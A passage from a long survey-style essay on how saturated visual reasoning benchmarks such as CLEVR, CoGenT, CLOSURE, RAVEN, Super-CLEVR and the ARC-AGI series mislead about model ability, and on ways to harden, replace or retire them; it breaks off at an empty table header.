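The last column shows that FiLM's accuracy on the old colours fell by 17.5 points after fine-tuning. If it had learned that any shape can have any colour, it would have done well on both palettes. It seems to have replaced its associations between colour and shape with the opposite ones.

Those associations are useful during training. In condition A, a red object is never a cube, so a model can judge shape partly by colour without being penalised. When Perez and colleagues asked what a big blue cylinder was made of, FiLM answered "rubber", although the cylinder was metal.

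Perez and colleagues also found a partial fix that needs no further training. For "How many cyan cubes are there?", they took FiLM's γ and β values for the same question about cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. FiLM then counted the cyan cubes correctly. The method could be used on only a third of the questions in condition B, but it raised accuracy on those from 71.5% to 80.7%. The image network did not change, so part of FiLM's problem must lie in how it translates an unfamiliar phrase into instructions.

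More recent models have the same weakness to very different degrees. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods, including its own, DEAL. The table shows six, all trained on condition A. LXMERT and ViLT are general transformers that had already learned from photographs with text.

| Model | Old colours (%) | Swapped colours (%) | Fall (points) |
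|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 | 35.9 |
| MDETR | 99.8 | 76.7 | 23.1 |
| DEAL | 99.2 | 88.2 | 11.0 |
| LXMERT | 99.1 | 86.7 | 12.4 |
| TbD | 98.8 | 75.4 | 23.4 |
| ViLT | 98.2 | 83.3 | 14.9 |

Nine of the ten methods have scores for both conditions. Their scores are within 1.8 points of each other on the old colours but spread over 24 points on the swapped ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.3, so a method's rank on the saturated test does not help predict its rank on the changed one.

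NS-VQA ties for first place on CoGenT's original colours and comes last on the swapped ones. Its hand-written code counts cubes of any colour equally well, so the fall probably comes from its object detector, which had no training examples for its separate category of red metal cubes. A system whose reasoning is perfect can therefore fall 36 points. CoGenT mainly tests whether a model recognizes shape and colour separately. That ability matters to anyone who wants to use the model, but a CoGenT score is weak evidence about multi-step reasoning.

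### Using familiar phrases in new positions

CLOSURE, a benchmark by Bahdanau and colleagues, does the reverse of CoGenT by keeping CLEVR's images and changing the questions. CLEVR's questions can identify an object by its position ("left of the cube") or by a match ("the same size as the cube"), but the generator uses matches in fewer places. For instance, it never uses them in questions that compare two objects, or together with "and" or "or". CLOSURE fills these gaps. A typical new question would be "How many things are either balls or cubes of the same colour as the cylinder?"

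Each of the seven tests has 3,600 questions. The module network in this table is the program generator with execution engine. Its last column gives results when it receives the correct program for each question instead of producing its own. All figures are averages over five or ten training runs.

| What the new questions contain | Guessing (%) | MAC on similar CLEVR questions (%) | FiLM (%) | MAC (%) | NS-VQA (%) | Module network (%) | Module network, correct programs (%) |
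|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with an object identified by position | 50 | 98.8 | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 98.1 |
| Position relative to an object identified by a match | 50 | 98.8 | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Comparison with a match | 50 | 99.2 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| Comparison with a match and a position | 50 | 98.9 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| Position "and" match | 12.5 to 50 | 98.9 | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 64.9 |
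| Simple description "or" match | 33 | 95.3 | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 | 44.8 |
| Position "or" match | 33 | 91.6 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 47.9 |

On CLEVR itself, these models scored between 97.0% and 100% in the same study. On CLOSURE, their averages over the seven tests ranged from 57% for FiLM to 77% for NS-VQA. Some of the scores are about what guessing would produce. The "or" questions have three equally common answers, and FiLM scored 34.4% and 35.2% on the two tests that use them.

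FiLM scores only 75% on the control questions, which are familiar questions like those in the last row, so it loses about 40 points on that row. Using its overall CLEVR score as the baseline would overstate the loss at 62 points.

NS-VQA's results show where its errors come from. Its vision works as well as ever, since the images haven't changed, and its code executes any valid program correctly. The only part left that can fail is the network that translates the question into a program. That network copes well with new comparisons but breaks down on "and" and "or". So NS-VQA fails CoGenT and CLOSURE for unrelated reasons, and neither failure involves the execution of reasoning steps. (One could object that working out what a question asks is itself part of reasoning. If so, NS-VQA's 99.8% on CLEVR overstated that part of its ability.)

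The module network's results in the last column are harder to excuse, because the network is designed so that a program can recombine its modules. Even when given the correct program, it does worse than on the control questions in six of the seven tests. The modules evidently learned to work in the arrangements that occurred in training, with each module relying on details of its usual neighbours' outputs.

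NS-VQA's accuracy on CLEVR was nearly identical in all runs, rounding to 100%. On the test that joins a simple description and a match with "or", the standard deviation between those same runs was 28 points. Copies of the model with nearly identical CLEVR scores had therefore learned quite different things about "or". Results on that test also varied between two versions of the MAC code. Hudson and Manning's original program scored 57.8%, and the rewritten version in the table scored 75.2%.

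*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* reports that the image network ResNet-152 scored 100% on familiar CLEVR combinations in every run. On unfamiliar ones, its average accuracy and the standard error of that average are both 33.29, which is possible only if one run got any answers right and the others scored zero. Testing only one run would therefore have shown either high accuracy or zero.

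### Letting people write the questions

CLEVR-Humans also uses CLEVR's images, but crowdworkers wrote its questions. They were told to ask something that would be hard for a smart robot, and one asked which object is the colour of grass. The set has about 18,000 questions for training and 7,000 for testing.

| Model | CLEVR (%) | CLEVR-Humans before fine-tuning (%) | CLEVR-Humans after fine-tuning (%) |
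|---|---|---|---|
| Question text only, no image | 46.8 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Stacked attention | 73.2 | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Program generator with execution engine | 95.4 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 57.4 | 81.5 |

MAC leads stacked attention by almost 26 points on CLEVR, but by only 7 on questions written by people when neither model has trained on such questions. Most of the improvement on CLEVR between 2016 and 2018 did not carry over directly. It did make the models better at learning the new questions, since MAC leads by 24 points after fine-tuning on them.

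This comparison also separates models with similar CLEVR scores. The program generator trails MAC by 3.5 points on CLEVR, but by 15 points on human-written questions after fine-tuning. According to Perez and colleagues, the program generator does poorly on questions that its fixed set of modules can't express, whereas FiLM can adjust its image features in new ways.

CLEVR-Humans is less useful than CLOSURE for diagnosing errors because it changes many things at once. A wrong answer can come from an unknown word, an unfamiliar sentence structure, a missing skill or a faulty question. Answer conventions also differ. People usually answer "what object" questions with a shape, and FiLM had to learn this. Hudson and Manning found that many of MAC's remaining errors involved skills that CLEVR doesn't cover, such as judging whether an object is stable, handling negation, or comparing distances.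 FiLM learned to answer questions about reflections and hidden objects but failed on hypothetical ones, such as which shape would be most common if someone removed the cubes.

People asking about the same pictures often ask questions that CLEVR's question families don't cover, so the fall to 57% doesn't show that MAC can't reason about what it learned in training.

### Moving objects without changing the answer

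An adversarial test searches for changes that cause errors, rather than fixing the change in advance. *Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) sets up this search as a game against a trained CLEVR model. The adversary, a neural network, receives a question and a list of the objects in the scene. It can move the objects, but it can't add, remove or recolour them, or change the camera or lights.

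Each move must pass two automatic checks. One program applies CLEVR's rules for valid scenes, including a minimum of 200 visible pixels per object. The other runs the question's functional program on the new scene and rejects the move if the correct answer has changed. Blender then renders the scene and the model answers again. The adversary gets 1 point for turning a right answer into a wrong one and 0.1 for changing an answer that was already wrong. It loses 0.1 if the answer stays the same and 0.8 for an invalid scene. It learns from these rewards alone, without access to the model's inner workings.

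A separate adversary trains on each group of 10, 100 or 1,000 questions. The table gives average accuracy over thirty runs, and the last column gives the worst result for a group of 10.

| Model | Before (%) | 10 questions (%) | 100 questions (%) | 1,000 questions (%) | Worst group of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network | 93.2 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 90.5 | 47 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 48 |
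| Program generator with execution engine | 96.9 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 48 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 69 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 60 |
| Transformer that reads a list of objects | 96.8 | 89.3 | 94.7 | 95.7 | 77 |

The most accurate models on CLEVR are also the hardest to fool, so in this case the last few points of accuracy do correspond to something beyond CLEVR. MDETR's error rate still rises sharply in relative terms, from 0.3% to 1.5% with groups of 1,000 and to 6.3% with groups of ten.

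These errors are rare in ordinary scenes. When Mouselinos and colleagues moved objects at random, with up to 5,000 attempts per question, accuracy fell by about half a point at most. An adversary that saw only the image and not the list of objects also reduced MDETR's accuracy only slightly. A CLEVR score is thus a fair guide to accuracy on typical scenes, but it is a poor guide to the worst case, which matters for a system that someone might deliberately try to mislead or that has to work every time.

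Whether the errors come from reasoning or vision varies by model. The transformer in the last row receives an exact description of every object, so errors in vision can't explain its 7.5-point drop. MDETR draws boxes around the objects it uses, and in the failures that Mouselinos and colleagues inspected, it had identified them all correctly, which also suggests a fault in the reasoning. They couldn't tell whether FiLM's errors came from reasoning or vision. Questions about counting and existence were the easiest to exploit, perhaps because they tend to need more steps.

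The claim that people would not be fooled has less support. In a small survey with 20 pairs of scenes, participants recognized 91% of the cases in which the answer had stayed the same. That is good for a tedious task, but below MDETR's 93.7% under attack. The figures aren't directly comparable because the survey asked people to compare two scenes. A proper test would give people and the model the same questions.

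### Training the same model on other scenes

A high score might also depend on the mixture of questions in CLEVR's training set. *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?* (Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake, 2018) tested this by training FiLM from scratch on ShapeWorld, which generates images of flat coloured shapes on a black background. The model sees a picture and a statement and decides whether the statement is true, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each type of statement had its own training set of 500,000 examples.

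| Type of statement | Example | Familiar scenes (%) | Scenes with new combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "There is a red square." | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Existence, one object in the scene | same statements | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Number | "At least two shapes are green." | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Quantifier | "More than half the pentagons are red." | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Position, two objects in the scene | a cross is left of a circle | 85.1 | 61.3 |
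| Relations between objects | "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape." | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Superlatives | "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle." | 50.8 | 50.2 |

FiLM learned to count and to handle "more than half", but it learned nothing about relations between objects. This is surprising because FiLM correctly answers 97.7% of CLEVR's questions, most of which involve such relations or similar comparisons.

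The failure depended on the order and mixture of the examples. When Kuhnle and colleagues trained FiLM first on two-object scenes and then on full scenes, it reached about 95% on relations. Mixing the two in equal parts also worked, but FiLM stayed at chance when two-object scenes made up 45% or 60% of the mixture.

FiLM's architecture can represent spatial relations, but learning them depends on having easier examples to start from. CLEVR supplies these, since many of its questions need only one or two steps. FiLM's high score is therefore partly due to its training set. However, Kuhnle and colleagues kept the settings that Perez and colleagues had chosen for CLEVR, and a version tuned for ShapeWorld might have learned relations without the easier examples.

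The first two rows of the table are also relevant to CoGenT. The last column gives scores on scenes with combinations, such as red squares, and numbers of objects that were withheld from training. FiLM scored 100% on familiar scenes in both rows, but it handled the new combinations much better when its training scenes contained several objects. A model can succeed by memorizing whole combinations when each picture has one object, but with several it has to tell a red square from a red circle and a blue square, which forces it to treat colour and shape separately. ShapeWorld withholds far fewer combinations than CoGenT, so this result doesn't contradict the large drops in score on CoGenT.

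### When the answer choices give away the solution

In all these cases, the original score at least accurately measured how well the model answered CLEVR's questions. On RAVEN, a high score can come from a flaw in the test itself. Chi Zhang, Feng Gao and colleagues released this benchmark of generated puzzles in 2019, modeling it on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last figure missing. The solver has to infer the rules that govern the rows and choose the missing figure from eight options.

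RAVEN's generator made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the correct one. If the answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the eight options are large, most are black and most are triangles, so anyone can find the answer without looking at the puzzle by picking the most common value of each attribute.

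In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2020), Sheng Hu, Yuqing Ma and colleagues exposed the flaw by training a leading model, CoPINet, on the eight answer options alone. It chose correctly about 94% of the time, compared with about 91% when it had the whole puzzle.

The corrected version, I-RAVEN, builds the options by repeated splitting. It starts from the correct answer, changes one attribute to make a second option, changes another attribute in both to make four, and changes a third in all four to make eight. Each of these attributes then has two values that occur four times each, so picking the most common values no longer identifies the answer. Without the puzzle, CoPINet fell to about 14%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. With the puzzle, it scored about 46%, well above chance, so the model had some ability to solve the puzzles, but only about half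 as much as its original score implied.

The check that uncovered this flaw takes little effort: removing the part of the input that the task supposedly requires and retraining the model. CLEVR included this check before release, using question-only models, which is why nobody has found an equally damaging shortcut in it. RAVEN had balanced its puzzles but not its answer options.

### Is it fair to expect this of a model?

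People usually defend a model that fails a changed test by saying that nobody trained it for that test. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that hold in its training data, and in CoGenT's condition A, no cube is red. Nothing in the data shows that this is an accident of the generator rather than a law of the CLEVR world. By this argument, a 23-point drop results from the training set and is not a mistake by the model.

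The defence is sound, but it concedes that a high score may not extend to new combinations. Readers take 98% to mean that a model knows what "red" and "cube" mean, and a model that knew both could handle red cubes even if it had seen none in training. If the score holds only for the combinations seen in training, readers need to know that. Bahdanau and colleagues add that CLEVR is an unusually favourable case because its training set is large, balanced and full of complex questions. Ordinary data cover the possible combinations much less evenly, so models that generalize poorly after training on CLEVR will probably do worse elsewhere.

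A stronger defence is that training on a few examples often restores the lost accuracy. Bahdanau and colleagues took 36 examples from each of their seven tests, repeated them many times and mixed them into the CLEVR training set. MAC's average over the tests rose from 74% to 90%. NS-VQA reached 100% on every test when the examples came with their programs. Without them, it had to find the programs by trial and error. It still reached at least 99.5% on six tests, but only 51.2% on questions with "and", because its search never found the right program.

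A gap that 252 examples can close is small in practice, and the ease of closing it suggests that the models already had most of the necessary parts. But once a model has trained on the new combinations, its score on them no longer measures systematic generalization. Someone who fixes "and" this way still doesn't know how the model will handle the next untried construction. CoGenT's repair took far more data, 30,000 examples, and lowered FiLM's accuracy on the old colours by 17.5 points. Mixing old and new examples, as Bahdanau and colleagues did, may avoid that loss.

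Other researchers have changed the model or its training data so that the model generalizes to new combinations without training on them. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the modules in the older network passed too much information to each other. In their replacement, Vector-NMN, each module outputs a short list of numbers instead of a three-dimensional block. When given correct programs, Vector-NMN averages 94% on CLOSURE, against 74% for the older network. When it has to translate the questions into programs itself, its average drops to 76%, because its translator is no better than the others.

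*Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (Akyürek and Andreas, 2022) changes the training data and keeps the architecture the same. The method divides each image into a grid of visual codes and uses statistics to find which codes tend to occur with which words. It then swaps pairs of words throughout a training example, along with the matching codes. Swapping "yellow" and "green" in the question, answer and image produces a new example that is still correct and may contain a green cube. This raised an ordinary transformer's accuracy on CoGenT's swapped colours from 73.3% to 85.9%.

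The same method lowered the transformer's accuracy on standard CLEVR from 93.6% to 92.0%. Anyone choosing a model by its CLEVR score would have rejected the change and preferred NS-VQA, which scores almost 8 points higher on CLEVR but 22 points lower on the swapped colours.

Such repairs show that neural networks can avoid these falls. They don't quite show that a model has discovered the general rule for itself, because the swapping method builds in the assumption that colours are interchangeable. The source of an improvement can also be hard to trace. DEAL gets 88.2% on the swapped colours, and Du and colleagues credit its special training, but their version without that training gets 84.3%, which is 11 points more than the plain transformer of Akyürek and Andreas. This is probably because DEAL starts from an object detector pretrained on photographs, which may well have included red boxes.

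### Repeating the tests with vision-language models

Pretraining causes a more basic problem for testing today's vision-language models. CoGenT depends on knowing that the model was not trained on red cubes, but a model pretrained on a large part of the internet has been trained on many. A good score on condition B would then show that the model can recognize red cubes, but it would not be evidence of systematic generalization. The same doubt applies to LXMERT's relatively small drop.

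Researchers can still train a vision-language model on one synthetic world and test it on another. *DynaPix* (2026) does this with a video task in which models must identify the true continuation of a scene. Its training data come from CLEVRER, a video relative of CLEVR in which simple objects move and collide. Training raised accuracy on CLEVRER from 42.1% to 86.7%. Accuracy also rose on two simulators that the model had not trained on. On MoVi-A it was 39.3% before training and 48.1% afterwards, and on Physion it climbed from 17.5% to 48.4%.

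Only a fifth of the 45-point gain carried over to MoVi-A, and it varied by question type. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 89.3% on questions tied to an event, such as a collision, but only from 30.2% to 36.8% on questions tied to a point in time. The model seems to have learned something general about events and very little about how long things take. The larger gain on Physion is harder to interpret because the untrained model scored so low there that some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer this kind of question.

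Another approach is to combine questions that are separate in CLEVR. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes two counting questions about the same scene and asks the model to compare the two counts, add them or find their difference. CLEVR has no questions about differences. Before using a counting question, the construction program reruns the question's functional program on the scene and checks the result against the official answer. It also stores both counts with each new question, so a researcher can see whether a model that gives the wrong total miscounted or counted correctly but failed to combine the numbers.

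The adversarial game would also suit these models. It doesn't depend on what a model was trained on and requires only the model's answers, so researchers could run it even on a commercial system whose training data and inner workings are secret.

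## Hardening, replacing or retiring a saturated test

FiLM scores 97.7% on CLEVR but only 53.3% on Super-CLEVR, which has the same kind of questions but harder pictures. NS-VQA scores 99.8% on CLEVR and 92.8% on Super-CLEVR. The harder pictures widen the gap between the models from two points to almost 40. A harder test may not stay hard for long, though. In the ARC-AGI series of visual puzzles, AI systems did poorly on the first version for about five years, but a model reached 99.9% on the third less than six months after its launch.

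Besides making the scenes harder, researchers can keep a saturated test for a narrower purpose, switch to photographs, write new questions or change the task.

### Keeping the old test for a smaller job

A saturated test can still catch regressions, where a new version of a model loses an ability that an earlier version had. Developers often retrain or compress their models, and a fall from 99% to 90% on an easy test is a clear warning that something went wrong. CLEVR is well suited to this because it is large, a program can score it exactly, and the results can be split by question type. Such a check would detect losses like FiLM's 17.5-point drop on familiar colours after fine-tuning on new ones.

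Small falls in score mean much less. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 97.5% in September, according to *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests. The newer model gained 0.8 points on ARC-AGI-2, but neither change is large enough to act on.

An old test can also be used to track cost after accuracy stops improving. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model cost roughly $2,000 per ARC task in December 2024. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (July 2026) lists a score of 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents per task, about a hundred-thousandth of the cost.

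A test that is too easy for the largest models may still be hard for other models. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde considers ARC-AGI-1 unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, if one ignores large language models and methods that use a lot of synthetic data. Training MAC and FiLM on a tenth of CLEVR's questions followed the same idea and separated them by 30 points.

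All of these uses fail if developers start training on the test, because the score then stays near 99% even while related abilities get worse.

### Turning up the generator

CLEVR's generator can produce a harder test by using more objects, longer programs, objects that hide more of one another, or a wider range of shapes and attributes. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) mostly changes the shapes and attributes, replacing the cubes, spheres and cylinders with 21 models of cars, buses, bicycles, motorbikes and aeroplanes. Parts can differ from the whole, so a blue car may have a red door. Some versions also add dots, stripes or checks.

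The table gives accuracy at three levels of visual difficulty. In the first three Super-CLEVR columns, each model was trained and tested at the same level. P-NSVQA is the authors' own extension of NS-VQA.

| Model | CLEVR (%) | Easy: plain vehicles (%) | Default: parts that differ (%) | Hard: parts and textures (%) | Trained on easy, tested on hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 97.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 50.5 | 56.0 |
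| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.4 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 79.7 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 95.2 | 92.8 | 92.7 | 73.1 |
| P-NSVQA | near 100 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 79.8 |

The new test clearly separates models that CLEVR couldn't. Part of FiLM's sharp drop may come from the smaller training set rather than the vehicles. All the models trained on 200,000 questions, compared with CLEVR's 700,000, and when Hudson and Manning cut CLEVR's training set to a quarter, FiLM and two other models scored between 50% and 77%.

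The added difficulty is almost entirely visual. Li and colleagues found that a simple network could translate over 99% of the questions into correct programs. P-NSVQA's advantage also comes from how it handles uncertain vision. Suppose the object detector gives an object a 51% chance of being a car and a 49% chance of being a bus, and the question is about the only bus in the scene. NS-VQA labels the object a car and finds no bus. P-NSVQA keeps both probabilities, multiplies probabilities across the steps of the program, and picks the answer with the highest product. This gains three points, well beyond the standard deviation between runs (0.4 points for NS-VQA and 0.1 for P-NSVQA).

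Textures barely hurt NS-VQA if it has trained on them. Its score falls only 2.5 points from the easy level to the hard one. When it trains on plain vehicles and meets textures only in the test, it falls 22 points. A higher setting therefore stops being hard for some models once its training data are available, and a test whose makers withhold the new setting from training is likely to last longer. (It then measures something different, namely how well a model copes with change.)

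Li and colleagues did not change two of the settings. Their scenes still have three to ten objects, and they still reject any scene in which too little of an object is visible. Both settings relate to MAC's most common errors on CLEVR, which involve counting and heavily hidden objects.

If occlusion is increased until an object is almost completely hidden, the image may no longer show the answer the generator recorded. Scores would drop, but so would the noise ceiling, and the test might not distinguish between models any better. Anyone who increases occlusion needs a rule for when a question becomes unanswerable, or a panel of people to check.

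Longer programs may also fail to make the task harder, because a generator can add ten operations that a model can skip. The task reliably gets harder only when the effective question gets longer.

### When the generator becomes a training set

A generator like CLEVR's produces unlimited questions with exact answers, which also makes it a good source of training data. A model trained on a million questions from the same 90 families has in effect seen the test, even if no test question has leaked, so hiding the answer key doesn't help. A fresh test set from the same program would expose a model that memorized particular questions, but not one that has practised on questions of the same kind.

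Reinforcement learning has made such data more attractive. In this method, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Counting questions suit it well because the program only has to compare two numbers, and nobody has to write out the reasoning. In early 2025 the open-source project R1-V trained a small vision-language model this way on about 70,000 counting questions about images from CLEVR, a saturated benchmark, and then tested it on counting in scenes from Super-CLEVR, CLEVR's harder successor.

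This complicates results such as InternVL2.5's 90.25% on CLEVR "without training". The phrase means only that the researchers who ran the test did not train the model themselves. It does not cover the developer's training data, and there is more doubt about that data for models that have since gone through reinforcement learning on visual puzzles.

A model does learn from training on a generator's output, but a test from the same generator can exaggerate how much. In the DynaPix experiment, only a fifth of the gain on CLEVRER carried over to the unfamiliar simulator MoVi-A.

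To protect a synthetic test, its makers can publish the benchmark but not the generator, or publish the generator and keep some of its settings secret for the test. The ARC Prize Foundation reports record scores only on private and semi-private tasks, to limit overfitting and contamination, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Public examples can still reveal a lot about private ones. TBPN Digest reports that Mike Knoop of ARC Prize ruled out a strategy in which a laboratory would record the public games, put the patterns it found into a model's instructions, and use them to do better on the private games. Secrecy also does not guarantee that a benchmark will resist saturation for long, since the few private benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample were about as saturated as the public ones.

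### Moving to photographs

Photographs contain clutter, odd angles and thousands of kinds of object, so they can't saturate for the reason that CLEVR did, which is that its world is tiny. The benchmark GQA applies CLEVR-style questions to them. Li and colleagues ran their models on it, and the order changed:

| Model | Super-CLEVR, default (%) | GQA, photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P-NSVQA | 95.8 | 39.7 |
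| NS-VQA | 92.8 | 39.6 |
| Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | 89.1 | 56.1 |
| MDETR | 82.4 | 61.7 |

These four models rank in the reverse order on photographs, except for a tie at the bottom. The concept learner used a different implementation on GQA. A harder synthetic test can evidently separate models without predicting which will do best on real images.

One of Super-CLEVR's diagnoses did carry over to GQA, though. People often give more detail than necessary, as in "the large bus behind the cyan car" when there is only one bus. MDETR, trained on Super-CLEVR questions full of such detail, scored 90.4% on similar questions and 66.3% when Li and colleagues removed the surplus words. NS-VQA's score hardly changed. When the researchers removed surplus detail from GQA's questions, MDETR lost 14.6 points, against 7.0 for NS-VQA and 2.6 for the concept learner. The synthetic test had correctly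 identified a specific weakness, even though its overall ranking was wrong. CLEVR's makers had hoped their benchmark would be used to find such weaknesses.

Test designers have less control over photographs than over rendered scenes. CLEVR's colours are equally common, whereas in GQA "white" appears more than 50 times as often as "gold", so a model can score well overall while doing poorly on rare colours. On a version of Super-CLEVR with a similarly uneven mix of objects and colours, the concept learner scored 91.1% overall but 60.6% on the rare ones.

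Labels also become less certain. In *V-PROM*, Teney, Wang and colleagues (2020) rebuilt Raven-style matrices from photographs. A row might show three heart-shaped objects, and the solver picks the missing ninth image from eight candidates. They cropped the images from an existing collection and took the object counts from people's captions, such as "five bowls of oatmeal". They had to remove "five o'clock" by hand. They also dropped the attribute "open", because an open door looks nothing like an open bottle.

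People scored 77.8% on V-PROM, after skipping 4.5% of the puzzles. Teney and colleagues attribute the errors to miscounting in cluttered scenes and looking for more meaningful patterns than the intended ones. They also acknowledge that more than one candidate can be a plausible answer. If a model scored 85% on this test, it would be hard to tell whether the remaining 15% were mistakes or plausible answers marked wrong.

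### Renewing the questions

Another option is to keep changing the test. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, traces how benchmark makers have tried to keep test questions out of training data. Early tests relied on fixed splits with hidden labels. As models began to train on much of the web, researchers started checking afterward for overlap between test questions and training data. The newest approach is to keep producing questions, either by having people try to write ones that current models get wrong, as on the platform Dynabench, or by using events that happened after a model's training ended.

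Regularly replacing the questions protects against memorized answers better than any audit. It costs more, and it makes scores harder to compare over time. If the best model scores 70% on the March questions and 74% on the September questions, the models may have improved or the September batch may be easier. The usual remedy is to run a few old models on every new batch, which works only while those models remain available.

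Replacing a test's questions doesn't guarantee that it will distinguish between models, either. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly, yet its top models were almost exactly level at about 79%. For CLEVR, an adversary that rearranges the objects, as in the experiments of Mouselinos and colleagues, would be more useful than another 150,000 ordinary questions. But the adversary searches for scenes in which a particular model fails, so two models' scores come from different questions.

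### Changing the task: ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3

The ARC-AGI series is the best-documented case of a visual test whose makers replaced it each time models caught up. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one gives only general help with the next.

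ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the first version and made the rules harder for the reasoning models that had begun to solve it. ARC-AGI-3 changed the task to small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs.

| Version | Launch | People | AI at launch | Best score by late November 2026 |
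|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 97% and 98% (two people) | unsolved until about 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60% on average | 0% to single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% | 0.26% | 100%, or 81.2% under standard conditions |

ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch of ARC-AGI-2 that plain language models scored 0%. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 per task, according to eWeek. Later that year, scores depended heavily on the test conditions. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in its own competition reached 24% on private tasks at 20 cents per task. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that by Christmas the start-up Poetiq had scored 75% on the public tasks at just under $8 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the competition's winner a year later scored 91.25%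 with an open-source program that runs offline.

ARC-AGI-3 became saturated much faster. ARC Prize (2026) reported a best AI score of 0.26% when it launched the test in late March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that last figure. Under the standard conditions, a model keeps only the notes it has written when it goes from one move to the next. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning and can condense a long history. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with the adapter.

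The two set-ups use the same games, so comparing them shows a ceiling effect. Astra's scores across its six levels of reasoning effort range from 17.5% to 62.7% under the standard conditions, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 score within a point of each other on the main leaderboard, both between 97% and 98%, but under the standard conditions Faisal reports 49.8% for Argon and 81.2% for Fable. Taking help away from the models may be the easiest way to harden a saturated test, since nobody has to write new questions.

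The choice of test conditions changes which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, at 100%, but trails Fable 5.2 by 11 points without it. ARC Prize now publishes both results. The standard conditions allow a comparison on equal terms, and the adapter is closer to how customers use the models.

The human figures in the table also measure different things. The 60% on ARC-AGI-2 is the average tester's score. ARC Prize often says that people can solve all of it, which is true in the sense that at least two testers solved every task that remained after selection. AI passed the average score in 2025, at least on the public tasks, but it still hasn't passed people by the second standard. On ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, which favours humans because it leaves out those who gave up. Astra still needed fewer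 actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

Faster AI progress surely explains part of the drop in the tests' lifespans from five years to less than six months. But the later tests also attracted more attention and prize money from the start, and a developer who does well on one version has most of the tools needed for the next. According to Faisal, the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require new ideas as well as the discovery of existing rules.

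### Near the ceiling on one visual test and far from it on another

Two tests published in autumn 2026 show how little a high score on a saturated visual test can imply about performance on other visual tasks. One of them, Humanity's Sixth Sense, has 522 questions about things that photographs and video clips imply but do not show, such as whether two more books would fit on a shelf or which way the wind is blowing a flag. Answers are free text, and a grader accepts one only if it meets every point of a human-written rubric. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports a human score of 93.1% and a best model score of 53.6%.

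VIALS-AA has 161 tasks about scientific images. In one, the model must find a numbered protein spot on a gel and estimate its molecular weight. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times, drew grids and reference lines, and apparently measured the printed label instead of the spot. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score, 64%, in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026). It leads Astra by two tasks, which is far too few to rank them.

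Five models with a published score on Humanity's Sixth Sense share exactly the same score on ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | Humanity's Sixth Sense (%) | VIALS-AA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
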